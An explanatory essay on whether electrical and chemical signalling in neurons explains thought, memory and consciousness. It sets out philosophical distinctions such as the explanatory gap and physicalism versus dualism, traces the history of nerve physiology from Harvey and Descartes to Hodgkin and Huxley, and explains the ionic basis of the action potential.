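# Whether electrical and chemical signalling in the brain is enough to explain thought, memory and consciousness

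## The claim that brain signalling explains the mind, and what would count as a gap

Neuroscientists explain the behaviour of people and other animals by the activity of nerve cells, which influence one another electrically and chemically. Many neuroscientists and philosophers think this activity accounts for the whole mind, including perception, thought, memory, decision and conscious experience (what it is like to see, feel or think something). In their view, explaining the parts of the mind that nobody can yet explain will take more research of the familiar sort, not a new kind of science. Some opponents think the mind is not physical at all. Others accept that the brain does everything a mind does but doubt that any description of a brain could show why experience comes with its activity.

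A nerve cell, or neuron, has a cell body, short branches that receive signals, and usually one long fibre that sends them. If the incoming signals shift the voltage across the cell's membrane far enough, a brief, self-renewing voltage pulse, called an action potential or spike, travels down the fibre. The fibre ends at synapses, its junctions with other cells. At most synapses, the arriving spike makes the fibre release a chemical transmitter, which makes the next cell more or less likely to fire a spike. Scientists know of more than a hundred transmitters, according to a New Hampshire Public Radio essay (2016).

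Suppose a woman comes down to breakfast. Molecules rising from the coffee pot bind to receptor cells in her nose, which send spikes to her brain. The smell reminds her of the kitchen of the house she grew up in. Neuroscientists call the lasting physical change in the brain that stores such a memory an "engram". Neurons in her brain and spinal cord then send spikes to her arm muscles, and she reaches for a cup. Throughout this, the coffee smells a certain way to her.

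### The narrow claim and the wide claim

The claim that brain signalling is enough to explain thought, memory and consciousness has a narrow and a wide version. The narrow version is that voltage changes in nerve cells, together with the chemicals that cells release to influence one another, are enough. The wide version adds the rest of known brain biophysics, including the brain's structure, gene activity, supporting cells and electric fields.

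The best-known statement of the view is broad. It comes from Francis Crick, who shared the discovery of the structure of DNA and later turned to neuroscience, and who called it the Astonishing Hypothesis in his 1994 book of that name. He wrote that a person's joys, memories and sense of free will are the behaviour of "a vast assembly of nerve cells and their associated molecules". A few pages later he restated the idea and added "and other cells". Crick also argued that explaining the brain may require going down from circuits to cells, and from cells to ions and molecules, but no further than atoms. An atom's chemistry depends almost entirely on the electric charge of its nucleus, so a chemist who knows that charge can ignore what the nucleus is made of.

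Evidence against the narrow claim is easy to find. The woman kept her memory of the kitchen for years without thinking of it, so something other than moment-to-moment signalling, presumably the structure of her brain, must have preserved it. If biologists found that supporting cells help to hold such memories, that would be further evidence against the narrow claim but would not affect the wide one. Anyone who objects that the mind needs more than firing neurons therefore has to say whether the additional factor lies outside known biophysics or is merely something other than spikes and transmitters. Only a factor outside known biophysics would bear on whether a new kind of science is necessary.

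### Three senses of "sufficient"

"Sufficient" is ambiguous too, and here the ambiguity does more damage.

- **Production.** Brain activity is enough to bring the mind about. Whenever the right pattern of activity occurs in the woman's brain, she smells coffee.
- **Constitution.** Her smelling coffee consists in that activity. Nothing further is going on.
- **Intelligibility.** Somebody who fully understood a description of the activity could see from it why she smells coffee, and why it smells to her as it does.

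Each of these is stronger than the claim that the mind needs a brain. If an injury destroys the sense of smell, the injured tissue was necessary for smelling, but it may not have been sufficient. *What Neuroscience Cannot Tell Us About Ourselves*, in The New Atlantis, bases its criticism on this distinction, arguing that neuroscience has found necessary conditions for awareness and behaviour but has given no satisfactory account of sufficient ones.

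One thing can produce another without constituting it, as a struck match produces a flame. Philosophers have looked for a closer relation that would rule out this kind of separateness, and the usual candidate is supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) introduces it with David Lewis's example of a picture made of dots. Two such pictures cannot differ in being symmetrical or cluttered without differing somewhere in their dots. Likewise, if the mental supervenes on the physical, no possible world could match ours in every physical respect and differ from it in any mental one. Yet even supervenience may fall short of constitution. The facts about Socrates fix the facts about the set whose only member is Socrates, but a set is a very different sort of thing from a man. Some dualists accept such a necessary connection between brain and mind while insisting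 that the two are distinct.

Philosophers disagree about whether, if physical processes make up the mind, understanding those processes in enough detail would show why they do. The Open University's free philosophy course *Introducing consciousness* argues that it would, and compares the mind to a television set. A set whose components work as they do must show moving pictures, and anyone who follows the circuits can see why. The course concludes that if consciousness is physical, a detailed enough account of the underlying properties should likewise make it obvious that they are sufficient for it. The philosopher Joseph Levine drew the opposite conclusion from the case of pain, in the argument that gave the explanatory gap its name.

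Working scientists seem to distinguish reducing the mind to the brain from explaining subjective experience, at least when asked about each separately. *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience* (Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,657 neuroscientists. About 64% agreed, partly or totally, that all mental activity is reducible to the functioning of the brain. Only 38% agreed that neuroscience can explain, or one day will explain, the existence of subjective experience. So at least roughly a quarter of the sample agreed with the first statement but not the second. However, only 1.39% of the researchers who received the invitation responded, and the topic may have attracted people who already cared about it. The answers were also somewhat inconsistent. Since 43% agreed that mental activity is *not* entirely reducible to the nervous system, some respondents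 must have agreed with both that statement and the first one.

### Physicalism and dualism

Physicalism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical or wholly determined by the physical. It allows one kind of mental state to correspond to different kinds of brain state. A creature with very different brain chemistry from ours might also have headaches, and a physicalist would say that its headaches, like ours, are made up of physical states.

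Dualism is the view that mind and body are both real and fundamentally different in kind. Substance dualists believe in a non-physical thing, such as a soul. Property dualists believe that there is only the brain, but that some of its properties, typically those of conscious experience, exist in addition to its physical ones. The Open University course illustrates how property dualism differs from physicalism by supposing that God made the world by fixing the basic physical facts. A physicalist would say that God then had nothing left to fix, while a property dualist would say that some facts remained and that God could have fixed them differently.

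Dualists also disagree about whether the mind affects the body. Interactionist dualists hold that it does, so the woman's wish for coffee helps to move her arm even though the wish is not part of her brain. Epiphenomenalists hold that causation runs only from brain to mind, so her brain gives rise to the smell of the coffee, but the smell has no effect on anything she does. Epiphenomenalists can accept that brain activity is enough to produce the mind, but they deny that it constitutes the mind.

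Philosophers disagree about whether the mind is physical. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* from a 2020 poll of philosophers, 52% accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind, 32% were against it, and most of the rest gave another answer. Dualism drew 22% on a separate question about consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003) ranks it second in popularity after materialism, an older name for physicalism.

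### Three kinds of reduction

Critics often call the whole approach "reductionist", which can mean at least three things. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* (Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson, 2026) distinguishes them using research on memory. Methodological reduction is the research strategy of intervening in small parts, for instance by switching chosen cells on with light, to learn what causes what in the whole. Explanatory reduction is the thesis that a complete understanding of memory will refer only to the lowest-level relevant parts. Ontological reduction is the thesis that circuits and systems have no properties beyond those of their parts and processes. Mace and colleagues defend the strategy as indispensable but judge the explanatory thesis premature and probably inadequate for memory. That judgement doesn't imply that memory involves anything non-physical. Someone may need to mention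 circuits, habits and the layout of a childhood kitchen to explain a memory, and still believe that it consists entirely of physical parts and their interactions.

Emergence raises a similar problem because it can be weak or strong. Crick pointed out that a benzene molecule has properties that are not a simple sum of those of its twelve atoms, yet chemists can calculate its behaviour from the atoms and their interactions. Such behaviour is weakly emergent, meaning that it follows in principle from the laws of the parts. Strongly emergent behaviour would not follow from those laws even in principle, so only strong emergence would count against the wide claim.

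### The argument that no gap needs new science

The case for the view, as scientists tend to make it, has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Every step that anyone has studied between sense organ and muscle runs on known physical and chemical processes.
2. Nobody has found a step that lacks a physical cause.
3. The complexity of the brain accounts for what remains unexplained.
4. So explaining the mind requires no new kind of science.

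In his introduction, Crick wrote that neurobiologists cannot prove there is no soul, but that as things stand they don't need one to explain behaviour. Physics is incomplete at very small distances, at very high energies and in very strong gravity, but most scientists think this hardly matters for the brain. Crick attributed slow progress to the "sheer variety and complexity" of the processes, and expected that understanding the brain might take concepts nobody had yet put into words. In Scientific American's *Unlocking the "Mystery" of Consciousness*, Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt similarly root feelings in the general functions of living bodies and set out to explain them without any new or mysterious physical principle.

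This is an argument from experience, not a proof, and its weight depends on which steps people have studied. Physiologists have followed signals in from the nose and out to the arm in great detail. They know much less about the steps between, where the woman recalls the kitchen and decides to have a cup, and that is where a defender of a non-physical mind would expect that mind to act. The physicist Don Page writes in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020) that there is "virtually no direct evidence" either way on whether the Core Theory (the Standard Model of particle physics plus gravity) fully describes the physics of conscious beings. Yates argues in *The Causal Argument for Physicalism* (2005) that physiology's success in explaining bodily movements is compatible with strongly emergent mental properties. He says that evidence good enough to exclude them would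 have to include a worked-out physical account of the mind, which science lacks.

These objections weaken premise 2 but give no reason to think it false. The physicist Adrian Kent, in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), accepts that present physics describes living creatures very well and that any new effect would have to be very subtle. He still gives "significant, if not overwhelmingly high" credence to undiscovered laws that connect consciousness with matter, but he relies on philosophical arguments about consciousness and cites no anomalous behaviour in nerves.

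### Three kinds of gap

What "unexplained" means in premise 3 now matters a great deal, because people use the word "gap" for three different situations.

A **causal gap** is a physical event in the brain that known physical causes would not be enough to produce. There would be one if a neuron on the way to the woman's arm fired and its inputs, its chemistry, the surrounding fields and random molecular noise could not together account for the spike. One confirmed case would refute the argument. It would also violate causal closure, the principle that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause or has its chances fixed by physical causes. The physicist Sean Carroll has written that non-physical mental causation would "overthrow everything we think we have learned about modern physics". J. Brian Pitts quotes this remark in *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation*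 (2019) and agrees with part of the case behind it, that if physical fields or particles carried psychic powers, experimenters ought to have found them by now.

Even if there were a causal gap, physicists might still be able to study the mind. Max Tegmark, in *Consciousness as a State of Matter* (2014), reasons that if a person's particles obey the known laws, then a soul has no effect on them. If they disobey those laws because a soul exerts a force on them, physicists could study the laws it follows, as they have with other new forces. That would be new physics, but it is less clear whether it would be a new kind of science.

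A **knowledge gap** is a detail of a known kind of process that nobody has yet worked out. There are a great many, including which cells hold the woman's memory of the kitchen and how the smell of coffee reaches them. When Navarro-Peña and colleagues asked what percentage of the brain is understood so far, the average answer was 31.6%. In an earlier essay, *Night Thoughts of a Quantum Physicist*, Kent points out that nobody worries about the lack of a mathematical theory of digestion, because people believe they know in principle how to restate any fact about digestion as a fact about chemicals in the gut, and how to derive that fact from known laws. Premise 3 is most plausible here. A large knowledge gap is not evidence of a causal gap, though it could hide one.

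An **explanatory gap** is the apparent failure of any physical account to show why a brain process is accompanied by experience. Levine introduced the idea in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983) by comparing the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres (thin nerve fibres that stand in here for whatever the physical basis of pain may be). Physics and chemistry explain how moving molecules do what heat does, such as expanding the mercury in a thermometer, and this leaves nothing more about heat to understand. The firing of C-fibres likewise explains what pain does, since it carries the effects of an injury to the mechanisms that pull the hand away. But it does not explain why pain feels the way it does, because nothing about the firing seems to fit that feeling better than some other.

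Levine considered the reply that explanation always stops somewhere, just as no one derives the strength of gravity from anything deeper. He found it odd that a brute fact should turn up only in highly organised systems such as brains, since physicalists expect such facts at the most basic level of nature. He did not conclude that physicalism is false. He allowed that pain may be the firing of C-fibres even if nobody can see why, which in the terms used above would be constitution without intelligibility.

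Premises 1 and 2 do not address this gap. Even if every step from the coffee pot to the woman's hand had a known physical cause, that would leave open why the coffee smells like anything to her. Premise 3 addresses it only if we assume that the explanatory gap is really a knowledge gap, which more detail will close. In the Navarro-Peña survey, fewer than two in five neuroscientists expected neuroscience to explain experience. PhilPeople asked philosophers whether there is a "hard problem" of consciousness, David Chalmers's name for the task of explaining experience itself. Of the 998 who took a position, 62% said yes. Crick himself thought that scientists might one day be able to say exactly which neurons behave in which way when a person sees red, but that this "may, or may not" suggest why the person sees red and not blue.

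## Blood, water pipes and nerves: earlier physical explanations of the body

Physiologists have already closed many gaps in our knowledge of the rest of the body, which supports the expectation that more research will close those about the brain. Two examples from the seventeenth century support this expectation in different ways. William Harvey correctly explained the movement of the blood by treating the heart as a pump. René Descartes explained the movement of the limbs by treating the nerves as water pipes. Although he was wrong about almost every part, physiologists still look for the kind of physical explanation he wanted.

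### Harvey's arithmetic

Most physicians in the early seventeenth century followed Galen, a Greek doctor of the second century, in believing that the liver makes blood from food and that the body uses it up. The English physician William Harvey attacked this view in 1628 by estimating how much blood the heart pumps out. *Harvey on the Circuit of the Blood*, an English version of two chapters of his book, contains the calculation. He had found more than two ounces of blood in the left ventricle of a corpse (the chamber that supplies most of the body). He assumed that each beat expels at least an eighth of the contents and that the valves stop it from flowing back. Then he multiplied by a thousand beats, which he considered a low count for half an hour. At one drachm per beat, with eight drachms to the ounce, the total is 125 ounces.

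| Blood expelled per beat | Total after 1,000 beats |
|---|---|
| 1 drachm | 10 lb 5 oz |
| 2 drachms | 20 lb 10 oz |
| Half an ounce | 41 lb 8 oz |
| 1 ounce | 83 lb 4 oz |

Harvey thought that every one of these totals was more than a human body holds. His lowest figure, just under four kilograms, is a little less, since an adult has about five litres of blood. His figure for sheep also falls short, at three and a half pounds in half an hour against the four pounds or so that he found in the animal. But his argument doesn't depend on the totals being that large. He allowed that the whole mass of blood might take an hour or even a day to pass through the heart, and pointed out that food still could not replace it at that rate, so the same blood must be coming back. He had also greatly underestimated the flow, since a resting adult's heart pumps roughly five litres a minute.

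Other evidence was consistent with the calculation. Butchers who cut the neck arteries of an ox could empty the animal of blood in under a quarter of an hour. *Milestones in Understanding Pulmonary Circulation* describes an experiment in which Harvey tied bands around people's arms. A tight band stopped the pulse and left the arm cold and pale, with collapsed veins. A looser band let the pulse through, and the veins below it swelled because blood still arrived through the arteries but could not return.

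Harvey never saw how blood gets from the arteries into the veins. He wrote that he was still working on it, and he died before Marcello Malpighi found the connecting vessels with a microscope. This was purely a gap in knowledge, since Harvey knew that there had to be a passage and what it had to do. After Malpighi found it, nothing about circulation remained to explain. Circulation just is blood going round the body, and a pump, valves and a closed set of vessels make blood go round. Nobody could sensibly suggest that an animal's blood might go round in this way while the animal lacked circulation. People could still ask what makes the heart contract, or what the blood carries, but those are questions about other processes.

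### Descartes's fountains

Descartes accepted Harvey's claim that blood circulates, but not that the heart pumps it. He believed that the heart was hot and that drops of blood swelled on entering it, which forced the blood out into the arteries. He claimed that this followed from the structure of the heart as necessarily as the motion of a clock follows from its weights and wheels. His error shows that an explanation can make a process look inevitable and still be false.

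Descartes used the heat of the heart to explain how animals move. He wrote his *Treatise on the Human Being*, also known as the *Treatise on Man*, in the early 1630s but held it back when the Church condemned Galileo, so it appeared only in 1662, after his death. The treatise asks the reader to imagine a body that is only a machine made of earth. In this machine the heart heats the blood, and the liveliest and finest parts of the blood rush straight up to the brain. Tiny holes in the arteries there let only the finest parts through, and these are the "animal spirits". Galen had used this term for whatever passes between the brain and the nerves, but never made clear what it was. Descartes turned it into a physical fluid, something like a very fine wind or a pure flame. The spirits fill the cavities of the brain, pass through pores in their walls and run down the nerves, which are pipes. When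 they enter a muscle, it swells and shortens, pulling on a limb.

Descartes had seen water pressure move statues in the royal gardens and even make them play instruments. He compared the parts of these machines to parts of the body. In his comparison, the nerves are the water pipes, the muscles and tendons are the devices that the water drives, the heart is the source and the cavities of the brain are the storage tanks. An object that acts on the senses is like a visitor who steps on a hidden tile and makes a statue of Neptune come at him with a trident.

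Descartes' best-known example is a foot too close to a fire. The fast-moving particles of the fire push against the skin, which tugs on a thread that runs up inside the nerve. The other end of the thread opens a pore in the brain, and spirits flow out through it, down the nerve and into the muscles that pull the foot away. The response requires no decision, and physiologists now call it a reflex. Descartes concluded that we need no soul to explain movements like this, only blood and spirits, kept in motion by a fire in the heart that has the same nature as the fires in lifeless things.

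Descartes did not think that a machine could reason. In Part Five of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he argued that we could not tell a machine built like a monkey from a real monkey, but that we could tell a machine built like a person from a real person. The machine might utter words when touched, perhaps crying out that it was hurt, but it could not put words together to answer whatever people said to it. It might also do some things better than we do, but it would fail at others. He called reason a "universal instrument", whereas a bodily organ needs a particular arrangement for each action, and he thought no machine could have enough arrangements to cope with everything that happens in a life. He therefore held that God creates the rational soul separately and joins it to the body. He placed the soul's main seat in the brain and compared it to a fountain keeper who stands at the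 tanks and can redirect the water. He also held that the soul, rather than the bodily machine, feels pain. When something pulls a nerve thread so hard that it snaps, the brain moves in a certain way and the soul has the sensation.

Descartes also had religious motives for this. He thought that people who believed their souls were like those of animals would expect no more after death than flies and ants can. But his argument about reason does not depend on his religion. He argued that no arrangement of matter could produce a conversation, which amounts to claiming a causal gap. His premise was that every kind of action needs its own machinery. That was true of fountains and clocks, but a computer can run any number of programs on the same parts. Descartes seems to have underestimated matter because he judged it by the machines he knew. His argument also concerns only what people can do, so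 it has no bearing on why a burn hurts.

### Swammerdam's frogs

The idea that nerves work hydraulically had problems from the start. The French philosopher Pierre Gassendi thought that nerves were too soft to transmit the force that moves a limb, as Heimburg recounts in *Physics of Nerves and Excitatory Membranes* (2026). Gassendi proposed that a nerve transmits only a command, and that the muscle's own machinery produces the movement. Thomas Willis, an English doctor, examined nerves under a microscope and found no channel in them.

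Jan Swammerdam, a young Dutchman, carried out the decisive experiments. In Paris in December 1664, he cut the heart out of a living frog, and the frog kept swimming. It stopped when he removed its brain. These results fit Descartes's account, but when Swammerdam stroked the cut ends of the nerves with his scalpel, the muscles contracted even though they were no longer connected to the brain. He then removed a whole thigh muscle with its nerve attached. When he held the muscle by its two tendons and pinched the nerve with scissors, the muscle shortened and drew his hands together.

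A follower of Descartes could have replied that some spirits remained in the severed nerve. Descartes himself had noted that severed heads go on moving and biting the earth for a while. A second experiment was harder to answer. If a muscle contracts because fluid pours into it, its volume must increase. Swammerdam sealed a frog's heart inside a glass syringe with a drop of water in its narrow end, so that any swelling would push the drop outwards. When the heart contracted, the drop moved inwards. He then tried a thigh muscle, with its nerve poking out through a small hole, and when he irritated the nerve the drop hardly moved.

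Both results contradicted Descartes, but they also disagreed with each other. Swammerdam trusted the wrong one and concluded that muscles shrink when they contract. He explained away the disappointing result from the thigh muscle by saying that the experiment was very delicate and that the muscle had lost its blood supply and the opposing muscle it normally pulls against. In fact, muscles keep the same volume when they contract. The heart probably seemed to shrink because it squeezed air trapped inside it. Swammerdam was right that no fluid inflates a muscle, but the thigh muscle result he dismissed was better evidence for this than the heart result.

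Swammerdam had little idea what travelled along a nerve. The nearest comparison he could find was the motion that runs through a long plank when someone taps one end. This gave other physiologists nothing to work with, and many of them continued to believe in animal spirits. Even Herman Boerhaave, who edited Swammerdam's work for publication more than fifty years after his death, still believed in them.

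### From spirits to electricity

In the 1780s, someone in the laboratory of the Italian anatomist Luigi Galvani touched the nerve of a dissected frog with a scalpel just as an electrical machine across the table gave off a spark. The frog's legs convulsed. Galvani later found that he could make frogs' legs twitch without the machine by pressing the bronze hooks in their spinal cords against an iron railing. He concluded that muscles store their own electricity, like a Leyden jar, a foil-covered glass jar that holds an electric charge. Alessandro Volta replied that the current came from the contact between two different metals, the principle on which he later built the first battery. Galvani answered with an experiment that used no metal to complete the circuit. He put a frog's leg in one vessel of water and its nerve in another, and the leg contracted whenever he joined the vessels with wet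 paper.

Each man was partly right, since both animals and pairs of metals can produce electricity. But the old idea that nerves carry a fluid partly survived. Bechtel and Vagnino (2022), in *Figuring out what is happening*, observe that Galvani and others assumed electricity ran through nerves "much like water in pipes", because they thought electricity was a weightless fluid.

Galvani had relied on the twitching of frogs to detect currents. The Berlin physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond used a galvanometer, in which a current turns a magnetised needle, and for his work on nerves he gave the coil more than 24,000 turns of wire. He found a steady current between the cut end of a nerve and its outer surface. When he stimulated the nerve repeatedly, this current weakened and sometimes reversed. In 1848 he declared that he had proved "the identity of the nervous principle with electricity" (quoted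 in Finkelstein, 2006, *Emil du Bois-Reymond vs Ludimar Hermann*). Worried that his metal scalpel might be causing the current in muscle, he tried preparing frogs' legs with his teeth, but this crushed them, and he eventually settled on a letter opener made of buffalo horn.

The steady current in a muscle came from cutting it, not from the metal contacts. Hermann, a student of du Bois-Reymond, found that the more carefully he avoided injuring the muscle, the weaker the current became. Physiologists later explained that an intact cell has a voltage across its membrane but no such current, and that a cut lets the current flow.

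By then Hermann von Helmholtz had also found that the signal in a nerve travels much more slowly than an ordinary electric current would. The physiologist Johannes Müller had thought it too fast for anyone to measure. Helmholtz stimulated a frog's nerve at different distances from the muscle and compared the delays before the muscle contracted. His preliminary report, *Vorläufiger Bericht über die Fortpflanzungsgeschwindigkeit der Nervenreizung* (1850), put the delay at between 0.0014 and 0.0020 seconds for nerves 50 to 60 millimetres long, which gives a speed of between 25 and 43 metres per second. *Measurement under uncertainty* (Şerban, 2025) gives his result as about 27 metres per second and explains why it was awkward for du Bois-Reymond. Currents in metal are faster by orders of magnitude, so something slower, probably chemical, had to be happening along the nerve.

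The electrical change might still have been a side effect of the real signal. Julius Bernstein, another of du Bois-Reymond's students, tested this in 1868 by measuring how fast the change travels. It lasts only about a thousandth of a second, and a galvanometer of the time needed seconds to respond. *From Bernstein's rheotome to Neher‐Sakmann's patch electrode* describes how he built a turntable that stimulated the nerve several times a second and connected the galvanometer only for an instant, at a chosen delay after each stimulus. By varying the delay, he could plot the whole pulse piece by piece. It moved at 28.7 metres per second, close to Helmholtz's figure. This match made it much harder to dismiss the electrical pulse as a side effect, though it did not prove that the pulse was the signal.

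In 1902 Bernstein proposed that the voltage comes from potassium ions (charged potassium atoms), which are more concentrated inside the cell than outside. The membrane lets them out more easily than it does the negative ions they leave behind, so the inside becomes negative. In his theory, a stimulus briefly breaks down this barrier and the voltage collapses. If he was right, the voltage should rise steadily with temperature, and in his measurements on muscle between −2 and 36 °C it did. But the theory also implied that the voltage could fall only to zero, and in 1868 he had recorded it going past zero and reversing. He left the reversal out of his later account, passing over a correct result of his own as Swammerdam had. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley later rediscovered the reversal, and explaining it required a second ion, sodium.

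### What survived the hydraulic nerve

Physiologists still roughly accept Descartes's outline of the reflex, in which a stimulus starts a chain of physical events that ends in a movement, although nerves are not pipes, muscles do not inflate, and the cavities of the brain hold no spirits. As each mechanism failed, they replaced it with another physical one, and none of the failures gave them reason to attribute the movement of a frog's leg to a soul. Şerban finds the same pattern within the nineteenth century. Hermann's chemical theory replaced du Bois-Reymond's theory of electrical molecules and was later replaced itself, but the measurements survived, as did the working assumption that only physical and chemical forces act in the body. The present account of the nerve may change too. Heimburg writes that it leaves out several experiments, and that some researchers attribute nerve action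 partly to mechanical or thermodynamic effects, which would also be physical mechanisms.

This record is a good reason to expect that if the current explanation of some brain process fails, its successor will also be physical. It is a weaker reason to think that existing science is enough. In Descartes's physics, matter acts by pushing on other matter, which could not explain how nerves work. To explain them, physiologists needed electricity, which hardly anyone understood in the 1630s, and a theory of charged particles in solution, which chemists worked out only in the nineteenth century. *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* treats the arrival of animal electricity as a revolution in the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's sense, in which scientists replace a whole framework and not just part of it.

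Explaining the nerve required physics that Descartes did not have, but it did not require a separate science of life or mind. The same physics applies to nonliving things. Volta's battery produces a current without any animal tissue, and the equation Bernstein used for the voltage of a muscle fibre applies to any suitable membrane between two salt solutions.

### Brains and the best machine of the day

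Scientists have often described the nervous system in terms of the technology of their time. Descartes compared it to fountains and a church organ. Galvani compared muscle to a Leyden jar, which was advanced equipment at the time. Helmholtz, working in the early years of the electric telegraph, described nerves as sending messages to the brain. Since the middle of the twentieth century, scientists have compared the brain to a computer, using terms such as information, programs and feedback. Nigro (2020), in *The Brain Electric*, adds that neurophysiologists depended on instruments that others had developed for industry and war, so technology affected what they could measure as well as what they could imagine. If every age describes the brain as its most impressive machine, and later ages find the description naive, people will probably find ours naive too.

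The pattern is looser than this suggests. Swammerdam's plank was not new technology, and Willis compared the spirits to waves on a river. More importantly, a comparison with a machine can be correct. *The Heart Renaissance* points out that Harvey lived when people commonly used water pumps in mines and to fight fires, which gave him an idea that Galen could not have had, but the heart is still a pump. Harvey's comparison survived because his calculations of blood flow supported it, whereas Descartes's failed because muscles do not gain volume when they contract.

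The argument does not apply equally to everything scientists now believe about the brain. Du Bois-Reymond and Bernstein measured voltage pulses in the nerves themselves, and their measurements will remain valid whatever machine people next compare the brain to. The idea that the brain is a sort of computer is a comparison, and it could be abandoned, as the comparison with fountains was. Neither the narrow nor the wide claim about brain signalling depends on it. The history is therefore a fair reason to doubt that anyone yet has the right concepts for how a brain produces thought, which is much what Crick expected, but it is a poor reason to doubt that the brain does so by physical means.

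## How nerve cells signal with ions and transmitters

Bernstein's potassium theory supplied half of the modern account of the nerve pulse, but it did not explain why the voltage reverses. In 1902, hardly anyone knew what happens where one nerve cell meets another. Physiologists have since worked out both processes in detail.

### The resting voltage

The membrane of a nerve cell is a film of fatty molecules called lipids, about five nanometres thick. Ions can hardly cross it except through proteins embedded in it. Some of these proteins are pumps, which use the cell's chemical fuel to push out three sodium ions for every two potassium ions they bring in. This keeps sodium concentrated outside the cell and potassium inside. Other proteins are channels, pores that ions drift through without the cell using fuel. Many channels admit mainly one kind of ion, and most of those that are open in a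 resting cell admit potassium.

Potassium therefore leaks out. Each ion that leaves takes a positive charge with it, so the inside becomes more negative and pulls harder on the potassium that remains. The net flow stops when this pull balances the tendency of the ions to spread out. The Nernst equation gives the voltage at which that happens:

E = (RT/zF) ln([ion] outside / [ion] inside)

E is the voltage inside the cell relative to the outside, R is the gas constant, T is the absolute temperature, z is the charge number of the ion (+1 for potassium), F is the charge on one mole of singly charged ions, and ln is the natural logarithm. At 18.5 °C, RT/F is about 25 millivolts (mV). In the squid's giant nerve fibre, or axon, the potassium concentration is about 20 millimoles per litre outside and 400 inside. The ratio of outside to inside is 0.05 and its logarithm is about −3, so E is roughly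 −75 mV. *Physics of Nerves and Excitatory Membranes* notes that the formula resembles a Boltzmann distribution, which also describes how air thins with altitude.

Very few ions have to move to produce this voltage. A squid axon half a millimetre thick has to lose about one potassium ion in six million, so the concentrations hardly change.

A real axon rests at a somewhat less negative voltage than −75 mV, where potassium would be in balance, because a little sodium leaks in and pulls the voltage towards sodium's own balance point of about +55 mV. Since neither ion is in balance at the resting voltage, both keep leaking, and without the pumps their concentration differences across the membrane would slowly disappear.

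### The action potential, phase by phase

The channels responsible for the action potential open and close according to the voltage across the membrane.

1. An incoming current makes the inside of the cell less negative, and some sodium channels open. If the shift is small, potassium leaves faster than sodium enters and the voltage returns to rest. In squid axons, a sudden shift of roughly 8 mV is enough to tip the balance.
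2. Beyond this threshold, the sodium that enters makes the inside more positive, which opens more sodium channels, which let in more sodium. The voltage shoots past zero towards +55 mV.
3. Within about a millisecond the sodium channels shut themselves off, a change known as inactivation. Potassium channels, which respond more slowly, are now opening.
4. Potassium flows out and makes the inside negative again.
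5. The potassium channels are slow to close, so the voltage dips below its resting level for a few milliseconds. Until the sodium channels recover from inactivation, the membrane cannot fire again, or needs a stronger push than usual. This is the refractory period.

Sodium thus explains the reversal. Hodgkin and Bernard Katz found that the spike in a squid axon shrinks when the surrounding fluid contains less sodium. *How is information transmitted in a nerve?* (Peyrard, 2020) reviews later work with radioactive ions, in which Hodgkin and Richard Keynes showed that sodium and potassium both run down their concentration gradients during a spike. Only the slow recovery afterwards uses metabolic energy, and a metabolic poison stops that recovery.

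The spike travels because some of the current entering at one point spreads along the inside of the fibre and pushes the next stretch of membrane past its threshold. The membrane behind the spike is refractory, or briefly unable to fire again, so the spike does not turn back. Hodgkin found evidence of this spread of current in 1937, when he froze or squeezed a few millimetres of nerve. The spike stopped at the block, but the nerve just beyond became much easier to excite. He also found that a fibre conducts about 30% more slowly in oil than in sea water, as expected if current has to complete its circuit through the surrounding fluid. In many vertebrate nerves, supporting cells wrap the fibre in an insulating layer of myelin, with gaps at which the spike renews itself. The fastest of these fibres conduct at around 100 metres per second.

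### The Hodgkin–Huxley equation

During a spike, the voltage changes the channels while the channels change the voltage, which makes it very hard to measure either effect alone. Hodgkin and Huxley got round this with the voltage clamp, a feedback circuit that holds the membrane at a chosen voltage by supplying whatever current is necessary. That current then equals the current the ions carry. When they removed the sodium outside the axon, the early inward current disappeared, so they could separate sodium's contribution from potassium's. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, turned the results into equations. In modern notation the main one is:

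C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

- V is the voltage across the membrane, and dV/dt is how fast it changes with time, t.
- C is the capacitance of the membrane, meaning the charge it stores per volt. It is about one microfarad per square centimetre.
- I is current supplied from elsewhere, such as an electrode or a neighbouring stretch of membrane.
- g_Na, g_K and g_L are the greatest possible conductances for sodium, for potassium and for a small leak of chloride and other ions. Conductance measures how easily current flows.
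- E_Na, E_K and E_L are the voltages at which each of these currents would stop. For sodium and potassium they are the Nernst voltages.
- m, h and n are numbers between 0 and 1 that track the state of the membrane. When the inside becomes more positive, m rises quickly and turns the sodium current on, h falls more slowly and turns it off, and n rises slowly and turns the potassium current on.

In the equation, any current that ions do not carry across the membrane changes its voltage. Each of m, h and n follows a rule of the form dn/dt = α_n(1 − n) − β_n n, where the opening rate α and the closing rate β depend only on voltage and temperature. Hodgkin and Huxley suggested that potassium might cross only where four particles in the membrane are all in the right position. If each particle is in position with probability n, the probability for all four is n⁴. They warned that this interpretation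 was "unlikely to provide a correct picture of the membrane".

To calculate the speed of a spike, Hodgkin and Huxley added a term for current flowing along the axon. This term includes the speed, so they had to guess a value and work through the equation step by step on a hand-operated calculator. The calculated voltage headed towards plus or minus infinity unless the guess was right, in which case it returned to its resting level. For a fibre whose radius, internal resistance and capacitance they had measured, they calculated a speed of 18.8 metres per second. The measured speed in that fibre was 21.2 metres per second.

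The equations count as an explanation because Hodgkin and Huxley took the constants from voltage-clamp records, in which no travelling spike occurs, and did not adjust them afterwards, whereas anyone with enough adjustable constants can fit a curve to a spike. The predicted conduction speed was about 11% too low, but nothing in the method guaranteed that it would be close. The same equations also gave the shape of the spike, the refractory period and the fact that an axon can fire when the experimenter switches off a current that was making it more negative. *Two scientific perspectives on nerve signal propagation* (Holland, de Regt and Drukarch, 2024) discusses the idea that scientists understand something better when they can answer more questions about what would happen if things were different. The equations did very well by that standard, since one can change the sodium concentration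 or the thickness of the axon in them and calculate the result.

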